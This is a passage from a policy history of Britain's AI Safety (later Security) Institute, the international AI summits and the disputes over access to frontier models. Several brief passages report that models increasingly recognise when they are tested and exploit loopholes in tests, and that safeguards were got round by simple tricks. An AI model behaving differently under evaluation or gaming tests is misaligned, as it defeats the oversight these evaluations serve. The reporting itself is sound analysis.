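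Other advisers lost their positions in the same months. The House of Lords committee's final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), records that the government closed the AI Council in July 2023 and disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that ministers had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks and were neglecting skills and industry's adoption of AI. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, replied that only the rhetoric had changed. Her claim had some support, since the department was still funding work on fairness and on businesses' use of AI. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, said he had closed the two bodies for the sake of agility.

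The committee agreed with Hall that the government's attention had shifted too far. The range of advice had narrowed, as Haas would expect, but there is no evidence that the network asked for the closures.

Hogarth faced the same complaint at his own hearing. Baroness Harding, who had held a similar post during the pandemic, pointed out that his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. He replied that threats to national security came first and opportunities would come later. Lawrence wondered why, if so, the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The taskforce broadened a little in October, when it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics team at Twitter, to help with research on social harms.

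The Taskforce never returned to its first purpose of spreading AI through public services. When it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, ministers left that work to other officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### The negotiation over model access

TIME reports that when Sunak announced access to the companies' models, his officials had agreed the phrase "early or priority access" with the companies but none of the technical details. The taskforce might receive the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are in effect the model itself. It could then run a model on its own secure computers, question it about classified subjects and examine its inner workings. Or it might get only a connection to a model on the company's machines, through which it could type questions and read the answers.

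The government asked the companies for their models' weights, and they refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from hostile governments and thieves. They also feared that if one government got the weights, others would demand them too, including some that were not democracies. Relations grew strained. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they had in mind by typing questions into the models, and they dropped the request. They conceded in private that asking had been a mistake.

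If the taskforce ran its tests on a company's computers, employees there could see them, and some researchers worried that the company might then adjust a model to hide dangerous behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they would ask it for equally demanding advice about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that a model able to help with the harmless virus could also help with the dangerous one.

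The arrangement was sensible, but the companies set its limits. Their promise about logs concerned their own servers, and TIME describes no way for the government to check that they kept it. The taskforce's September report had also said its researchers would work on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, which normally requires the weights. They could do this with models that other developers had released openly, but not with the ones the taskforce existed to assess. Irving later told TIME that the tests could find dangers but could not rule them out, that some necessary experiments were possible only inside the companies, and that he would ask for the weights again if his team needed them.

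The terms of access took months to settle. In late October the taskforce was still saying that it had been working with the companies to secure it. By then Sunak had decided against legislation for the time being, so the taskforce had no legal power to insist on access. Its successor, the new institute, would not have that power either. Donelan (2023) told the Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine what the government regulated.

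Officials concluded that they had to stay on good terms with the companies, because an offended company could end the tests by withdrawing its models. The government had some leverage, since the companies wanted to look responsible and their executives wanted to attend the summit. This was enough to make Britain the first country with an agreement of this kind, but not to get the models' weights. The leverage would presumably weaken after the summit.

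### Money, loyalties and conflicts of interest

Hogarth had invested in four companies that fell directly within his taskforce's scope, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. They were Anthropic; Conjecture, a London AI safety company; Lakera, which sells security tools for AI; and Stability AI, which makes image and language models. A critical test result or a new safety standard could have changed the value of any of these investments.

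The government said in June that Hogarth had agreed to sell holdings in companies that built large models or safety tools, but it did not name the companies. When the Lords committee raised the matter in September, he said that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official. He pointed out that the post was unpaid and that selling valuable shares to take it had been expensive. He welcomed scrutiny, but preferred to give details after the sales were complete.

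Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wrote to ask for more information. Munby (2023) answered on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed an agreement covering each of his holdings, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private. She also wrote that they were still putting the measures in place, four months after he had started.

In its report, the committee said that the government had taken the matter seriously and that there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the change in policy. But it objected to the secrecy, because ministers had set no deadline for confirming the sales and had said too little about the safeguards. It therefore recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

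The department's register, updated in February 2025, supplies much of what was missing. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at prices fixed as of June 2023, so he gained nothing from later events, and he gave up any profit from Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department considered outside the taskforce's scope, although Faculty was one of the taskforce's partners by October 2023. He had agreed to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. These terms are strict, and he would have been easier to defend if the government had published them in 2023.

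A second complaint was about the beliefs and connections of the people he brought in. In September *Politico* ran an article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". The connections are easy to find in the taskforce's own reports. Its early recruits included people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, all of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. ARC Evals, a partner, had grown out of an organisation co-founded by Christiano, who was on the advisory board, and Leung would be helping to assess her former employer's models.

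The government replied that the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules covered everyone it appointed. Those rules deal with shares, contracts and later jobs, but not with groups of colleagues who hold the same assumptions. The best defence of the recruits is that in 2023 very few people outside the companies knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of those who did worked for organisations like these. ARC Evals, for instance, had already examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

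The House of Lords committee accepted that the government needed such people but asked for safeguards. It recommended that officials invite outside critics to challenge their policies, and that the new institute appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers. When the committee asked Camrose what his department was doing about the risk of undue influence, he offered no new safeguards and talked about removing barriers for smaller companies.

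## The Bletchley Park summit and the summits after it

When Sunak announced on 7 June 2023 that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety, the taskforce that would supply its evidence had no chair and almost no researchers. The summit opened less than five months later, on 1 November, at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee had already suggested in 2018 that London hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. That committee worried mainly about biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of large technology companies. It thought fears of superintelligent machines were out of proportion, but those fears became the main subject of Sunak's summit.

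### Scope and guest list

Sunak appointed two representatives, known to diplomats as sherpas, to negotiate with other governments. One was Matt Clifford, who had advised on the taskforce's design. The other was Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government who had prepared G7 and G20 summits for Britain. Clifford described the work in oral evidence for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) on 8 November, two days before he left. He had arrived in the technology department only ten weeks earlier. In the run-up to the summit, he and officials spoke to the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly and then daily, and spent a lot of time with the European Commission. He had also worked with the Chinese government over the summer. Black's part is hard to judge because he did not appear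 before the committee and Clifford did not explain how they had divided the work.

According to Clifford, Sunak chose safety as the subject because of how the technology was about to change. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much, and neither governments nor the companies could predict what those models could do. This reasoning applies to the newest and most expensive models, called "frontier" models, and not to software already used to sort job applications.

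The word "frontier" had become common only that summer. In July, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a proposal for regulating frontier AI. One of them, Jade Leung, soon joined the taskforce. In the same month, four companies founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The network and the industry therefore both helped to supply the term that defined the summit. The industry may have liked it because rules for frontier models would not cover most other products.

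In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, puts the short guest list at just over a hundred people. He calls China's invitation a very big decision by Sunak, who had presumably secured American consent. Martin thought it was the right decision, because excluding China would not slow its development of AI, and a set of principles could not be called global without China.

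The organisers made China's invitation workable by dividing the meeting. Everyone attended the first day. On the second, Sunak met company heads and governments he regarded as like-minded (the G7 members, Singapore, South Korea and Australia) to discuss security testing. In a separate session, Donelan met ministers from all 28 countries, including China, to agree on a scientific report. Aaron Bell, a member of the Commons committee, asked whether China had refused to join the agreement on testing. Clifford replied that the organisers had never intended China to take part. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that the testing was intrusive enough to require governments that already cooperated on security.

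Nine developers received invitations to the second day. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Clifford's team added Elon Musk's xAI. It also added Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models, because the team wanted a participant who favoured open release.

### What governments and companies agreed

The 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) quotes its central claim that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. The signatories also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Governments had disputed what frontier AI was, and Clifford valued the declaration because it was their first shared statement on the question and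 because both the United States and China had signed it. The drafters had kept it general to get those signatures. Clifford told the committee that it was a communiqué and not a treaty, and that it created no formal obligations.

The agreement on testing was more specific. All nine developers agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for extreme risks before releasing them. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, but Clifford argued that governments could not rely on companies to keep doing this alone, because companies did not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them, and competition would make every month of delay a greater disadvantage.

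Clifford also said that governments needed to be able to test a model in every form in which the public could use it. If a company offered only a chatbot, testers could use the chatbot. If customers could retrain the model on their own data, testers had to be able to do so too. If the company intended to publish the model, testers needed access to the whole model. This principle fitted the compromise over weights that the taskforce was reaching with the leading companies. But the agreement was not law, and Clifford said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

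Ministers from all 28 countries also agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report before the next summit. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics, and a small secretariat in Donelan's department would support them. The experts would make no recommendations. Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair the work. Emran Mian, a senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, said that the government had got to know Bengio through the taskforce's advisory board. This is unusually direct evidence that a decision about the taskforce's membership affected the summit's outcome.

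South Korea agreed to hold another summit in about six months, and France one in about a year. Clifford called the short interval "a bit of a coup", because he feared that a slower process would always be out of date. When Bell asked whether these summits would also focus on safety, Clifford answered that Britain had proposed them on that basis and the hosts had accepted, but that the choice would be theirs.

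Sunak used the summit to make the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute. All the agreements governments made with one another or with the companies were voluntary, so they lasted only as long as the parties responsible for the next steps took them. The report was easier to sustain than the testing agreement because it needed only a willing chair and a modest British budget, rather than continued cooperation among nine competing companies.

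### Verdicts at the time

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought that Sunak had done well. He judged that the summit's results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. Important guests had confirmed very late, and the Americans' own announcements could have made Britain look lightweight. But he considered the summit's aims narrow and suspected that British influence had already peaked. Most of the leading companies were American, and the United States and the EU could soon turn voluntary arrangements into law.

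Martin agreed that the declaration and the testing agreement were thin on detail, and thought "conference" would have been a better word than "summit". He still defended the event because he thought the alternative was no meeting at all. He was troubled that the participants did not agree on the problem. He divided them into "doomers", who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, and "securo-pragmatists" like himself, who saw a series of separate, manageable dangers.

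Martin supported his view with an example from computer security. Governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data every day. A single precedent can't show that fears about AI are equally mistaken, but it illustrates how attention to catastrophe could crowd out a government's other work.

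Shortly before the summit, more than a hundred civil society organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, wrote to Sunak that he was missing an opportunity. They complained that the event was closed, dominated by large technology companies and focused on speculative dangers, and that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say.

When the MP Dawn Butler raised the exclusion of some organisations, Mian replied that the press had exaggerated the division between present and future risks. The government had published the names of the civil society groups that attended, and officials had held events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. Clifford added that in a session on bias, government researchers had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice to users who appeared to be working class.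 These replies show that the critics' subjects were on the programme, but they do not answer the complaint that the organisers had settled the main subject before most of the critics could influence it. Clifford himself said that the summit focused on catastrophic risk.

Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, pressed a similar point about domestic policy. He asked why, if bias counted as a safety risk, Britain had only a voluntary standard for disclosing how public bodies used algorithms. Those bodies had issued just six reports under it. The White House, by contrast, had drafted detailed requirements for federal agencies, covering uses such as policing and tenant screening. Mian answered that British regulators already had the powers they needed.

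### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain, the host at Bletchley, organised the Seoul summit of May 2024 with South Korea and so still helped to write the agenda. The organisers added innovation and inclusion to the theme but kept safety at the centre. Bengio's team presented an interim version of its report. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks that set out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. Governments agreed to work on risk thresholds of their own. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, as Ritchie and colleagues note, although a Chinese company joined the commitments.

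France set the agenda for the next summit, the AI Action Summit of February 2025, and shifted the focus away from safety, which had been the purpose of the first summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on international institutions, lists the summit's five workstreams as public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security.

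Members of the network had warned in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, that the summits' focus might drift. Their paper, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), had Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser on AI, as one of its main authors. Bengio and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI were among the others. The paper proposed that a core group of countries with advanced AI industries continue to focus on the most capable systems, while a second track, open to many more countries, dealt with AI's benefits. A small permanent staff would serve successive hosts, and past, present and future hosts would plan the agenda together.

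The Paris summit moved away from the focus on safety. In his speech there, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the event as a turn to "boosterism" that abandoned the earlier summits' caution. President Trump's return to office the month before explains Vance's speech but not the wider agenda, because France had already chosen the summit's themes.

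The safety frameworks that companies had committed to at Seoul continued to develop anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. Velasco and her co-authors also credit the Seoul commitments with giving the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI a starting point. The frameworks no longer depended on the next summit host's agenda once regulators and companies had taken them up.

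India named its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, set out his government's priorities in a foreword to that year's Safety Report. He endorsed testing models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but tied safety in the global South to inclusion and asked for fair access to data and computing power. Clifford had said that Bletchley left open, among other questions, what countries that used AI but could not afford to build it should expect from the countries that built it. Many governments therefore saw the change of theme as a correction, and it gave them a reason to attend.

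The network kept trying to influence the hosts. The Future of Life Institute (2026) addressed recommendations to Prime Minister Narendra Modi just before the summit. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about his report, Bengio said that he did not expect treaties to emerge but that informal coordination could still help. The summit produced a New Delhi Declaration and named the next two hosts. Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two priorities are prosperity from AI and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported from New Delhi.

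The series has thus outlasted both Sunak's government and its original purpose. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update published in July, found that the series had grown in size and reach, but that its secretariat was still improvised and each host still set its own agenda. The update again recommended two tracks and a more durable secretariat, which suggests that governments had not adopted the main proposals of 2025. Hosts do now know their turn further in advance, as the first memo had recommended.

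The same freedom to set the agenda probably kept the summits going. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* acknowledged in its original version that heads of government had committed partly because each could shape the event around national interests. A charter that confined the series to catastrophic risk would have protected its purpose, but France and India might not have wanted to host. Clifford and his colleagues had secured the next two meetings quickly by leaving the agenda to the hosts, and afterwards had no means of holding them to that purpose.

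Parts of the Bletchley design have reappeared elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes about six weeks in mid-2026 when G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian, France, and all 193 UN members opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Évian meeting resembles Sunak's closed session with companies and allies, and the Geneva meeting resembles the larger session that included China. Both Bletchley sessions took place in one building on the same day in 2023. China was also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization in mid-2026.

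### The Safety Report

Bengio's report has stayed closer to the purpose of the 2023 summit than the later summits have. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. Two shorter updates appeared that autumn. Bengio explained in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that capabilities were changing too quickly for governments to wait for the next full edition. The second full edition came out in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

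For the report's second edition, Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and cited the Bletchley Declaration in support. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered, but kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. The summits, which governments had created at the same meeting as the report, had meanwhile broadened their scope.

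The difference lies largely in who controls each. A different government takes over the summit every time, but Bengio has chaired the report from the start, and his writing team has full discretion over its content. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) states that the British government commissioned the 2026 edition. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat worked at the UK institute, and the others came from Mila, the research institute in Quebec where Bengio is scientific adviser. This arrangement has given the report the continuity that the summits lack, but it also makes the report dependent on Bengio's reputation and British money.

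The International AI Safety Report has writers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research, all part of the network. Sayash Kapoor, a critic of extinction forecasts, is also a writer, and his fellow critic Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to review the 2026 edition. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support this one.

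Some of the report's findings complicate the plan Clifford described in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that tested a model under the Bletchley agreement might therefore miss a dangerous ability. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* also reported that the number of companies with risk frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that how well the frameworks worked remained uncertain.

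It is harder to tell whether the report has changed any government's decision. The report makes no recommendations, so no one can count how many of them governments have followed. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but a minister risks very little by praising a scientific summary.

The report also has a larger counterpart in the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio chairs jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel released its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called them the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, although Bengio's other team had already published two full reports on the risks. Bengio and his colleagues say they narrowed the second edition of their report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. The panel's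 first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

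## The UK institute under three prime ministers

The British institute that supplies most of the secretariat for Bengio's report has operated under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and lost office eight months later. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, has quoted its warnings to MPs and asked it to propose international standards. No Act of Parliament required any of them to keep the institute, and it has no legal right to test companies' models.

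### From Safety to Security

The policy paper that launched the institute tasked it with testing advanced models, doing its own safety research and sharing its findings with governments. The paper also promised funding for the rest of the decade at the level planned for 2024–25, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. A later government could have broken that promise, but the institute did not have to justify its existence from scratch when Labour took over.

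The institute grew steadily. In May 2024 it had just over 30 technical staff and published test results for five models, all of which had safeguards that simple tricks could get round. TIME counted 16 models tested by January 2025, at least three of them before release, and the institute's own *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the total above 30 in December 2025. The AI Security Institute now says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The £100 million of 2023 was a starting sum rather than an annual budget, so the £66 million is not a cut.

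*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, although the developers still decided what to do about them. These findings are better evidence of the institute's effect on safety than the number of models it tested, which does not show whether testing made any of them safer.

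Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but also that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run with the Home Office, would study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the removal of bias, which ministers had included at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

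The timing suggests that Kyle wanted a name the Trump administration would find easier to accept, though ministers never gave that as the reason. The change was a smaller defeat for the network than it looked, because Kyle had given up the part of the work that mattered least to its members. The institute still studies alignment and whether models could copy themselves, do AI research unaided or evade attempts to control them, which were among the network's oldest concerns. The new name also tied this work more closely to the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director in 2025.

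### The personnel record

Haas expected experts to keep their influence by taking posts inside government. Few cases fit that expectation as neatly as this one.

| Person | Under Sunak | Under Starmer | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce, then of AISI | Chair of AISI | Chair of AISI |
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the taskforce, then of AISI | Director of AISI for part of the period | Head of the prime minister's AI Taskforce |
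| Jade Leung | Recruit to the taskforce, then AISI's chief technology officer | Chief technology officer and, from 2025, the prime minister's AI adviser | Vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce |
| Henry de Zoete | The prime minister's AI adviser | Outside government until March 2026, then a departmental adviser | Director of AISI |
| Matt Clifford | The prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit | Author of a plan for AI and growth, and the prime minister's adviser until 2025 | At Anthropic |

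De Zoete's return is the most telling case because a Labour government had little partisan reason to want him. Long before 2023, he had been a special adviser to Conservative ministers at the Department for Education. His official government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, states that he led AI strategy in Downing Street in 2023 and 2024, including the creation of the institute and the Bletchley summit. Official biographies tend to flatter their subjects, so this supports the view that he mattered but doesn't prove it. After leaving No 10, he became a visiting fellow at Oxford and helped write the 2025 proposals for the future of the summits. Starmer's government brought him back as an adviser on investment and AI, and he became the institute's director after Burnham took over.

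The biography also mentions investments in more than a hundred start-ups, without naming them. A public list would avoid a repeat of the argument over Hogarth's shares.

Leung's career in government shows how far the network's members moved beyond safety. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that she gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute, but also for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for "AI Growth Zones", areas set aside for data centres. A prime minister's AI adviser has to serve the prime minister's aims for AI, and for most of Starmer's time in office the aim was economic growth.

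Turnover has been higher among the institute's scientists than among the people who manage it and deal with ministers. Neither Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, nor Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist when TIME interviewed him, is on its current list of leaders. One of the two current research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, has been there since the beginning.

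The table could reflect a small circle holding on to power, or it could reflect how few people in Britain have run a government AI programme, in which case any prime minister who wanted one would end up with the same shortlist. It is hard to tell which without knowing who else ministers considered. Either way, people who shared a view of the problem in 2023 were advising the government on it three years later.

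### Burnham's AI Taskforce

On 10 August 2026 Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would run the new AI Taskforce inside the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham had just set up. Its name is similar to that of the body Ilott directed in 2023, but its job is wider. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the taskforce leads the government's effort to use AI for economic growth and better public services while preparing the country for the risks. It coordinates departments, while the institute tests models and does research.

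Ministers had intended the first taskforce, in April 2023, to do much of this, before Sunak and Hogarth turned it towards safety. Burnham has reunited the two purposes under an official who worked on safety in the years between. That could give safety more weight in decisions about growth or make it one of many priorities, depending on what the taskforce does when the two conflict.

In October, ministers extended two pilot schemes that had used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems. Officials at AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre also began to plan for a major incident involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an incident might spread faster than the emergencies that governments normally rehearse.

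### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the intention but announced no bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that a law in the coming year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers, but neither happened. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and by that summer they were talking about a larger, later bill that would also cover copyright.

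The pressure returned in the autumn of 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributes it to the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who said that AI companies were failing to act responsibly, and to reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Narayan responded at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the copyright argument overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is much weaker than a ban. A more basic weakness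 in Narayan's argument was that the models that worried people were being built in California.

Within days his tone had changed. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, told an audience at Imperial College London on 12 October that "we will legislate wherever necessary". The government chose to do so through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already well advanced and sets security standards for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

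Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause goes much further than that. She says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on the model. Smith objects that the government introduced this power at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. She also fears that companies would hold their models back from Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States.

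Her complaint about scrutiny is strong. The figures support her case less well. Britain had no law on frontier models, so such a law can't have caused the 7 per cent.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) notes that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Six days later, Downing Street was still saying that the government would pass the bill. Even after the bill passes, the AI provisions will need a consultation with industry and secondary legislation, which ministers draft under powers in an Act. If Smith has read the clause correctly, a cybersecurity law may give Britain some of the testing powers that Labour promised in 2024, but they would apply to a model because it supports an essential service, not because it is unusually powerful.

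### Seventeen days in autumn

By then, the institute's dependence on goodwill was plain to see. On 24 September 2026, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official explained that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched two versions of GPT-6. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

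The Trump administration then gave way. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an 11 October *Telegraph* report that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the gap between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

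In 2023 officials had worried about offending the companies, but had less reason to expect that an allied government would tell companies to withhold their models. A British statute would not entirely solve this problem, because an American developer that received a legal demand from London and a contrary request from Washington might decide not to sell the model in Britain.

In these weeks, people in Westminster began to ask whether the institute still suited its job. Taylor (2026) raised the question in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the parliamentary magazine *The House* on 23 October. Taylor describes a body that keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but treads "a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. The answers that followed differ mainly on what the institute's job is.

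Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that early access to models is too insecure a foundation for the institute, and that it should do more work that no foreign government can stop. It could help set requirements for the private firms that check AI systems, so that the national accreditation service could certify them. It could also take on neglected research, such as ways to verify a developer's claims or to trace which agent did what. Several other national institutes already use its testing software, Inspect, which could become the industry's standard tool. They concede that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's role, and warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

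The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to make the institute's testing compulsory. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), calls the institute's work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps around it. Ministers have no statutory power to obtain a model and no power to stop a release, and companies do not have to report incidents. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. This gap is more serious than the lack of guaranteed access, because a tester with access but no power to act on the results could only publish them or tell the minister.

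The two proposals are compatible, but they would produce different institutions. A body that certifies firms and maintains software needs customers, while one that can halt a product needs lawyers, an appeals process and some distance from the companies AISI now works with. Companies presumably found it easier to cooperate with the institute because it was not a regulator. The committee could preserve that cooperation by giving the legal powers to another body and leaving AISI as the technical adviser.

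### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Sunak and Clifford, who had negotiated with the companies in 2023, both later went to work with Anthropic. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, while he was still an MP, and Clifford joined Anthropic in 2026.

Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before taking a job within two years of leaving office. The committee saw a risk that people would think Sunak gave Anthropic unfair access and influence in government while ministers were deciding how to regulate AI. Its conditions, which ran for two years from his last day as prime minister, barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, using his government contacts to help it, advising it on bids or contracts with the British state, or drawing on privileged information from his time in office. Sunak told the committee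 that he would advise on global strategy and economic and geopolitical trends, but not on British policy. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he had founded with his wife.

The conditions were standard but weak. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it the same month, passing its work to other bodies. The two years ended in July 2026, a few weeks before the argument over access to Anthropic's models began.

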